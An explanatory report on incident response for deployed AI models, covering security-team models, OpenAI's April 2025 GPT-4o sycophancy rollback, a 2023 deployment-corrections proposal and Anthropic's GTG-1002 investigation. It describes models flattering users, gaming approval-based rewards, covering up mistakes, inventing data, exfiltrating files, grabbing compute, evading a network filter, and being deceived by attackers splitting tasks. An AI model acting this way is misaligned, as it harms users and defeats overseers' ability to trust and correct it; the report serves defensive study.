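# Incident response for released AI models: what CERTs, security operations centres, ISACs and product security teams can offer

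## How software security handles incidents, and how a released model differs

Incident response means noticing that something has gone wrong in a computer system, limiting the damage, fixing the cause and learning from the incident. Since 1988, governments, software companies and their customers have set up standing teams for this work. Four types have become standard: the computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT); the security operations centre (SOC); the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC); and the product security incident response team (PSIRT). Companies that develop AI models now need something similar, because some failures show up only after release, when people ask a model questions that nobody tried in testing.

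The four teams developed to handle flaws in ordinary software. Following one flaw from the first report to the published fix shows how they divide the work.

### One invented flaw

Suppose a company, Alder, sells a file-transfer server that hospitals use to exchange scans. The server has a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A request with an overlong file name skips the password check and lets the sender download any file on the machine.

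At two in the morning, analysts in one hospital's SOC see the server sending far more data than usual to an unfamiliar address. A SOC consists of the staff and tools that watch an organisation's systems continuously. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit research company MITRE, calls it the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". The analysts cut the server off from the internet, save its logs and work out from them that nobody stole a password, so the intruder must have used a flaw in the product. They cannot repair the flaw because they do not have Alder's source code. They do have authority over the hospital's own network, and MITRE advises every SOC to get that authority in a charter signed by the organisation's executives.

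SOCs have no single founder and descend in part from government and military operations centres. The CyberWire's *Security operations centers* includes the US Air Force's emergency response team in that history and dates its founding to 1993. TaoSecurity's *Network Security Monitoring History* (2007) gives 1 October 1992. The team joined a new Air Force information warfare centre in September 1993, which may explain the later date.

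The hospital reports the flaw to Alder's PSIRT, the team that handles flaws in the vendor's products. The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020), from the worldwide Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), distinguishes this team from a company's CSIRT, which protects the computers and networks the company runs. Alder's PSIRT first decides whether the report describes a security flaw. It then reproduces the failure on a test server, traces the cause, gets a fix written and drafts an advisory, the public notice that warns customers. In many companies the engineers who write the fix do not report to the PSIRT, which FIRST names as the main difficulty of that arrangement. PSIRTs developed inside individual vendors and have no common founding date. FIRST gave them their own framework after its work on CSIRTs showed how much their services differed.

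Alder's engineers find the fault in an open-source library, shared code that eleven other vendors also build into their products. Alder does not know all of them, and some are competitors. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University finds the other vendors, passes them the details in confidence and gets all twelve to agree on a publication date. Its long-time director, Richard Pethia, told Communications of the ACM that the centre had built fast, secure channels to about 800 software developers.

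CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988. According to Communications of the ACM, the network slowed so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. FIRST's account of its own history describes an uncoordinated reaction in which different groups duplicated work and sent out conflicting solutions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the new team within two weeks. In its announcement that December, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of system, so the centre would connect experts with each other and with the people affected. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes CERT/CC as the first computer security incident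 response team. Its founders expected many more to follow. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who led the response to the worm, thought a single team for everyone would fail because "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently".

Other hospitals are still running the vulnerable server. The first hospital tells the health sector's ISAC, a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat and incident information. The ISAC removes details that would identify the victim, then sends its members the signs of the attack and a stopgap measure, which is to block overlong file names at the firewall. ISACs go back to a US presidential directive on critical infrastructure of 22 May 1998. NSTAC, the committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, summarised the idea as a private body that would gather, analyse, sanitise and distribute such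 information. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* dates the first ones to 1999. The council also says many ISACs share information faster than their government partners, though this is the ISACs' own assessment.

### Disclosure, numbering and labels

The hospital, Alder and CERT/CC have said nothing publicly during this process. They are following coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Publishing immediately would alert criminals to the vulnerability before anyone could fix it, while waiting indefinitely for the vendors would give them little reason to hurry.

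This period of silence is called an embargo, which FIRST defines as a hold on publishing the details until the affected vendors can release updates or workarounds. Alder's embargo should be short because somebody is already exploiting the flaw, so silence now protects the attacker as well as the customers.

The flaw also receives a number and a score. The number comes from CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities that MITRE developed, and it lets twelve vendors and thousands of customers be certain they mean the same flaw. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. It depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs a password or a victim's click, and how far it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data. An attacker can exploit Alder's flaw over the internet with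 no password and no click, and can read every file but not alter or delete any. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, that scores 7.5, which ranks as high. A hospital with two hundred patches waiting can use such scores to decide which to install first.

What the ISAC may pass on before publication day depends on the label that the source of the information has put on it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels:

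- TLP:RED restricts the information to the individual recipients, for example the people present at a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it within their organisation and with its clients, where those people need to know. A stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
- TLP:GREEN opens it to a wider community, such as security staff across a sector, but keeps it off public channels.
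- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The hospital's warning would probably go out as TLP:AMBER. FIRST allows an "organisation" under the protocol to include all members of a sharing body, so every hospital in the ISAC could read it. On publication day the advisory goes out as TLP:CLEAR. Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label permits must ask the source, but the protocol is not a formal classification scheme and depends on people following this rule.

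### The incident handling cycle

The US standards agency NIST publishes a guide to incident response as Special Publication 800-61. Its 2012 edition, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, describes a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Responders who are cleaning one infected machine often find signs of another and return to detection. NIST considers detection the hardest part for many organisations, because security tools can raise thousands or even millions of alerts a day and few of them point to a real incident. Once responders have confirmed an incident, they rank it by its effect on the organisation's work and information, and by the time and resources that recovery will take.

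NIST replaced this model in April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), Revision 3 of the guide, explains that the circular model suited a time when incidents were rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and organisations that wait until a final meeting to discuss lessons learn them too late. Revision 3 therefore organises the work under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from every function feed into Improvement, a category within Identify.

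| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in Revision 3 | In the Alder case |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | The hospital keeps server logs and a list of whom to call |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) | Analysts spot the outgoing data and trace it to the product |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) | They disconnect the server, install the fix and restore service |
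| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | The hospital reviews why the server was open to the internet |

Nelson and colleagues also dropped the detailed instructions in earlier editions, because techniques change too quickly for a fixed document to keep up. They let organisations use whichever life cycle suits them, and many practitioners still think in the four phases. NIST now plans a revision for AI.

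### What changes when the product is a model

Put a chatbot in place of Alder's server and several steps of the story stop working.

The most obvious difference is in the repair. FIRST describes a typical remediation as a replacement file, a configuration change or a patch to the source code. Alder's engineers can point to the line that mishandles long names. A language model gets its behaviour from training, in which an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the output fits the examples and feedback that the developer supplies. An engineer who wants to stop the model from encouraging a user's delusions will often find no line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further, filter its output, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, go back to an earlier version (a rollback) or restrict who may use it. These measures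 are less precise than a patch. Further training can disturb behaviour that was fine before, and a filter can miss cases that its designers did not foresee. Engineers can still patch the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that fetches documents for it.

A model's failure is also harder to reproduce. Alder's server fails whenever it receives the long name. A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random from probabilities it has calculated, so the same question may get a dangerous answer once and a harmless one the next time. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain type. An analyst who repeats the question 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. If users hold a million such conversations a day, about 1,000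 of those conversations will include the dangerous advice. After a fix, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure before it can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate has fallen below one in 1,000.

A model can also do harm with no attacker and no breach. The legal definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to double a dose. The patient was allowed to use the chatbot, no data leaked and the service stayed up. Unless the advice broke some law or policy, the definition does not cover it, and a SOC that watches for intruders would not detect it. The closest Revision 3 comes to addressing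 such a case is to recommend that decisions about incidents take account of an organisation's other risks, including safety and AI risks.

Many products may also contain the same model. The developer trains and supplies it, and deployers such as banks, hospitals or software firms build it into their own products. Alder's shared library raised the same problem, because the twelve vendors each had to ship a fix. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every deployer in an afternoon, which is faster than any patch, but the change also affects deployers who had no problem and had built their products around the old behaviour. If the developer has published the parameters for download, it cannot recall the copies. In either case, the deployer is often the first to hear of the harm, while the developer has the means to correct it. Two points that Nelson and colleagues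 make about cloud providers also apply here: the contract should set out how responsibilities are divided, and a provider can spot trouble early because it sees events across all its customers.

That early view depends on evidence, and with a chatbot the evidence is in private conversations. An analyst can read the addresses, file names and volumes of data in the logs from Alder's server without learning much about any patient. To find out whether a chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself, a person or program has to read what he wrote. The developer may have deleted the text, or promised a business customer never to keep it. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a NIST event on AI incidents. In the same programme, Violet Turri of Carnegie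 Mellon, who compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity, notes how much the AI records rely on second-hand accounts.

### Four kinds of incident

Incidents with AI models fall into four kinds, and the main thing that separates them is who, if anyone, meant harm.

In an attack on the system, someone turns the model or its supporting systems against the people who run or use it. The attacker may steal the parameters, plant false examples in the training data, or hide instructions in a web page or email for the model to follow, a technique called prompt injection. Attacks of this kind are the most similar to the Alder case, and all four teams have a recognisable role in handling them, although vendors and researchers dispute which of these weaknesses count as vulnerabilities.

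Misuse leaves the system intact. A user gets the model to help with fraud, malicious software or a weapon, sometimes through a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. NIST's 2012 category of "improper usage", which covers authorised users who break an organisation's rules, is a rough precedent. NIST had in mind employees installing file-sharing software, but a public chatbot has far more users, and the developer knows most of them only as accounts.

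A malfunction is unintended harm from the model's own output or failure. Examples include a wrong dose, biased loan decisions, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever a distressed user believes. Product safety and medical device regulators have long experience with this type of harm, but computer security teams have little, apart from plain outages.

The last kind of incident is uninstructed action by an agent, which is a model with tools that let it run code, send messages or spend money over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent takes a significant action that nobody asked for and that breaks the limits the operator set. For example, an agent told to tidy a database might also delete the backups. To a SOC this looks like the work of an insider, because the agent uses valid credentials and an authorised account.

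Some incidents will be hard to classify because the same behaviour can belong to different categories depending on its cause or purpose. If an agent deletes backups because a stranger's email contained hidden instructions, the incident is an attack on the system, since the stranger intended it. Without such instructions, it is an uninstructed action. A jailbreak is misuse when the user wants the forbidden answer for themselves, and part of an attack on the system when they use it against someone else's product.

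Practitioners disagree about how far the existing cycle can cover all this. In the NIST programme Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that AI incidents need only the same planning applied to new assets, not a new discipline. His own examples still involve hard choices, since a responder may have to decide between stopping an agent halfway through a task, rolling back the model and cutting off a store of documents that other systems depend on. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also keeps the cycle but sees a problem in each phase. He says that the signs of trouble are now in the model's reasoning, and that containment has to limit what an agent may do rather than isolate part of a network. Recovery has to produce evidence for governance as well as a repaired system, and investigation fails unless responders captured the conditions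 for reproducing the failure beforehand, which would presumably mean the model version, its settings and everything it had been processing. Both men work for companies with services to sell, and both spoke in a session on AI systems under attack. Their case for keeping the cycle is strongest for attacks, because responders still have an intruder to find and shut out. When a model malfunctions without an intruder, "eradication" has to mean changing the product that everyone else is using.

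## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT and had hundreds of millions of users. Nobody had attacked the model, but the update made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they proposed, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI started releasing the update on a Thursday and had removed it by the following Tuesday.

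OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April, gave the cause as too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

### What the update changed

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in the final stage of training a chat model. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

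The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly.

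Users learned little of this at the time. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better memory, better problem-solving in science and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive.

### Why the tests missed it

Most of the checks before release came out well. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group liked the update.

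*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the winning candidate in that test, called HH inside the company, also made people more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article. Both the training and the test counted users' approval as success, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery was bound to do well in the test.

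Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some worried more about a change in tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user and opened a chat channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the user data were favourable, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

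No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for either. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### From release to rollback

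OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started right away. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By the time The Decoder reported the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already conceding that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

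OpenAI watched early usage for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, about three days after the release began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This was the fastest remedy available because engineers can edit the prompt without retraining the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), by the software developer and blogger Willison, contains both versions. OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had at first blamed the old wording, but the company later confirmed that it was not the cause. The new prompt was a stopgap that restrained a tendency the model still had from training.

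The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder (2025) reported that Altman promised paying users would get it later that day. OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own servers.

A rollback also restores whatever was wrong with the earlier version. OpenAI went back to a late-March release, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. Yet Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. Going back further would have removed the March gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August.

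### Who owned which step

The four phases of NIST's 2012 cycle fit the episode reasonably well, but several tasks within them had no apparent owner.

| Phase | What happened | Known owner |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | OpenAI had an earlier version ready but no test for sycophancy | None for the missing test |
| Detection before release | Testers sensed a problem; user data looked good | Model Behavior, which could warn but not block |
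| Detection after release | Users complained in public; staff watched usage | ChatGPT's product teams; none for signs of distress |
| Containment | New system prompt on Sunday night | ChatGPT's product teams |
| Eradication and recovery | Rollback to the March version | ChatGPT's product teams; none for the flattery that remained |
| Post-incident activity | Internal review and two public accounts | ChatGPT's product teams; none for contacting affected users |

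The most serious gap was in detection after release. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it was like a SOC that has analysts on duty but no alert for this kind of event.

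OpenAI measured the problem later, after GPT-5's release. Its safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure shows how many people in difficulty a change to the default model can reach, but it does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

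In its second account, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour such as sycophancy or deception as a reason to block a launch, even when metrics looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy to the release process. In some cases it would let volunteers try a version first, in an "alpha" phase. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

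OpenAI has partly kept its promise on announcements, which is the easiest one to check. Its release notes for January to May 2026 include five entries on changes to the tone or style of its everyday models. Few of the later entries mention limitations. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 but did not report this in the notes until 4 February, when it also admitted that it had reduced a second setting by accident. The notes do not mention an alpha phase, although OpenAI could have run one without announcing it there.

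OpenAI's monitoring after release seems to have improved since April, when the company relied heavily on complaints to identify the fault. On 6 June 2025 it rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

Evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its launch-blocking promise is indirect, because outsiders cannot tell whether the new rule has ever stopped a release. OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests, and GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o. Stanford psychiatrists, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The commercial pressure behind the original decision remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared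 a "Code Orange" because the safer model was not connecting with users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### The cost of taking a model away

The April rollback removed a version that was less than a week old, so few people can have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a long-standing model proved harder. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no notice period, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Altman gave way the next day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again.

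Some of the objections were practical. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 13 per cent described relying on the model for work, including one from a creative professional who called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, though the data show only an association. The posts came from 381 accounts whose owners cared enough to post, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

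The August removal had safety implications, although OpenAI had not presented it as a safety measure. The week before, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The protest therefore led OpenAI to restore access to a model with a known weakness. *Keep4o* campaigners could fairly reply that they had also lost a working tool overnight. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety problem in itself.

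Users also resisted a narrower correction. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #keep4o posts up to March 2026, treats this switching as part of the same dispute.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, except for some business and education uses that continued until 3 April. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, 15 days ahead. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would be about 800,000 people.

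OpenAI said nothing was changing for the time being in the API, the separate channel through which other companies' software uses its models. But Wu found that the API version matching ChatGPT's GPT-4o disappeared on 17 February. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so developers who had built on the later behaviour could not keep it. OpenAI has since sometimes given longer notice, as in May 2026, when it allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

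Advance notice helps with a planned retirement, but a developer cannot give three months' warning before it withdraws a dangerous version. The developer can reduce the disruption by finding the fault early, before users come to rely on the model in their work or habits.

### Quality problem or safety incident

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second account to a good post-mortem, the review a software company publishes after an outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". On that view, the April withdrawal was ordinary product work, in which users disliked a release and the company reversed it within days and explained why. NIST's definition of an incident probably would not cover it either. Companies also adjust the tone of their models every few weeks, and a response team that opened a formal incident for each adjustment would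 soon stop paying attention.

The argument for calling the episode a safety incident is that the model encouraged dangerous behaviour. When a tester pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits this exchange to Bloomberg. OpenAI itself wrote that such responses can raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span a much longer period and at least one began in March, so they are weak evidence about this particular update but better evidence that excessive agreement can be dangerous.

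Public officials have taken the second view. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies to demand safety testing, warnings and recall procedures, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Storyboard18 reports that the attorneys general also asked the companies to handle mental health incidents much as they handle cybersecurity breaches, with published timelines for detection and response. Unlike the US government's June 2026 order to withdraw Claude Fable 5, the letter did not order any company to withdraw a model.

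A formal response would have changed little between Sunday night and Tuesday, because OpenAI was already moving quickly. It could have helped before the launch, if the Model Behavior team had been able to block a release as well as object to it, and again after the rollback. A security team closes an incident only after checking that the intruder is gone. Similarly, OpenAI could have required the March version to pass a sycophancy test, or had a named executive accept the remaining risk in exchange for better maths and coding. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, and once HH was gone, the complaints about it were no longer a reason to act. The safety view is therefore stronger, at least when a model encourages people to harm themselves. The product team can still handle changes that merely make a model chattier.

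## A security operations centre for a deployed model

In September 2023, nineteen months before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers put one team in charge of detecting and correcting problems with released models, and suggested a security operations centre (SOC) as the template. The three researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had found very little public work on what a developer should do when a dangerous model gets past its tests. Theirs appears to be the first full plan.

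They expected tests to miss some faults. They also thought a released model could become more capable than the one tested, for example when outside programmers connect it to new tools or run it in a loop in which it sets its own next task. The plan was mainly about catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of several million deaths, but they assumed the same team would track smaller incidents too.

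### Why a SOC

An incident with a released model can involve product managers, safety engineers, senior executives, outside auditors, rival developers and government agencies. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a single owner so that all these people could act quickly. A large SOC already reads logs for signs of trouble, collects intelligence about attackers and sends staff to deal with incidents. For a model, the intelligence would include new ways around its safeguards, and the staff would trace the source of the model's odd behaviour as well as analyse malicious software.

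The paper does not insist on the name. It suggests that a trust and safety team, which deals with abuse and harmful content on an online service, could do much of the work. Its minimum requirement is that a developer be able to say who is responsible.

They adapted their four stages from NIST's 2012 guide:

- In preparation, the developer lists the threats it fears, sets thresholds for action and decides who may act. One threshold in the paper is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Crossing it would trigger an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers would keep the model and everyone else would get its predecessor.
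- In monitoring and analysis, staff sort alerts into real incidents, harmless activity that they already know about (such as an authorised security test) and false alarms.
- In execution, they contain the incident and then repair its cause. Containment sometimes fails. If the user has already circulated the pathogen design, banning him will not get it back, but restricting access may stop the next person.
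- In recovery and follow-up, the developer tests the repaired model, preferably with outsiders, before restoring it. It also works out why its original list of threats missed the problem.

Preparation matters most for customers. A hospital or power company that has built a model into its work may suffer more from the model's sudden withdrawal than from the fault that prompted it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wanted contracts that require such customers to agree in advance to corrections and to keep a backup, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

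### From one user to full shutdown

The paper's main contribution is a graded set of measures called deployment corrections. A developer can combine them, and the milder ones do not affect most customers.

| Type of correction | Example | What it costs other users |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting particular users | Block the account of someone designing a pathogen | Nothing, if the developer has the right account |
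| Limiting how often people use the model | Cap the number of prompts an hour after users build agents for a destabilisation campaign | Slower service, and some automated products stop working |
| Restricting abilities or features | Filter out viral genome sequences or code that looks like malicious software | Some legitimate researchers lose answers |
| Restricting uses | Prohibit applications where failure could injure people, such as self-driving cars | Customers in those fields lose the product |
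| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market | Everyone loses it |

Developers had already withdrawn models by 2023. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that withdrawal caused little disruption because few products depended on either model, and worried that companies would hesitate longer once customers had built on a model. The #keep4o campaign later gave this concern some support. The paper discusses rollback, which OpenAI chose in April 2025, mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the current version.

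Somebody has to be allowed to use these measures at night. One of the paper's invented cases begins at one in the morning, when a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. An automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers when users mark more than 3 per cent of responses as unsatisfactory. Analysts in the SOC read the remaining customers' faulty exchanges, find that they all concern biology and conclude by five o'clock that somebody has hacked the system. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team later discovers that the model itself was diverting other users' requests to get more computing power.

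The threshold in this story is hard to choose. Only about a tenth of the faulty answers reach a person who could mark them, so if the 3 per cent is a share of all responses, the rule would take effect only when about 30 per cent of responses were faulty, twice the rate when the trouble began. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but could cut off thousands of customers because of a single hour of poor responses.

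Automatic rules can also fail when a developer needs them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes an event at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 that involved a model in training, not a released one. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model getting round a network filter, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. By these times, monitoring was fast and most of the delay came in execution, the stage for which O'Brien and colleagues had recommended both automatic and manual triggers.

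### What developers have built since

Several developers now do much of what the paper proposed, though not always in a SOC. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of its Claude models, but it belongs to the company's Safeguards organisation, which makes it closer to the trust and safety alternative. The team published reports on misuse in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Microsoft has described a staged process for its own AI incidents. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would investigate and report misalignment, meaning AI actions that go against what people intended. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), the company disclosed six cases at the same time, in which models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

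Like OpenAI's investigators in April 2025, these teams cover misuse better than malfunction. Following the 2023 paper would not necessarily have closed that gap. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that some harms build up without any event that looks like an incident, and were unsure whether deployment corrections would be the right response.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's best-known investigation concerned misuse, and it shows what a team like this can do when there is an attacker to find. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored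 by the Chinese state.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse such work. The hackers claimed to be security professionals testing a client's defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This deceived the model and kept the campaign hidden for some time. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, so detection depended on the pattern across many requests.

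The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its automatic filters for cyber misuse and began building an early detection system for autonomous attacks. It told the public on 13 November, about seven weeks after the investigation ended.

Anthropic used the mildest type of correction in the 2023 paper, a restriction on particular users, and then improved its filters. Claude stayed available to everyone else. Banning accounts one by one warns the attackers that somebody has noticed them. O'Brien and colleagues mention that defenders sometimes let an intruder continue to learn who he is and what he wants. Anthropic could hardly have waited long, because the hackers were inside other organisations' networks and every extra day would have exposed those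 organisations to more harm.

Outsiders cannot judge how fast the response was. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts it banned, the date the campaign began or the date the last account stopped working. A SOC would normally want to know how long an intruder went unnoticed, but nobody outside the company can calculate that here. Anthropic also corrected the summary it published with the report. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, and the next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

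### The missing indicators

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces an attacker leaves, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files. A defender can search old logs for these traces to find out whether the same attacker has visited. The hospital's ISAC in the Alder case circulated this kind of information.

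CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who found "nothing in the report" from Anthropic that defenders could act on. He added that the hackers used ordinary tools that existing products already detect. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and rated the report 90 per cent boasting. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted to know more about how the system had worked, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed. She argued that defenders would find it harder to prepare for the next campaign without those details.

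Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with whom it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. There are sound reasons for caution, since attackers can learn from published indicators what to change, and publication can expose the victims.

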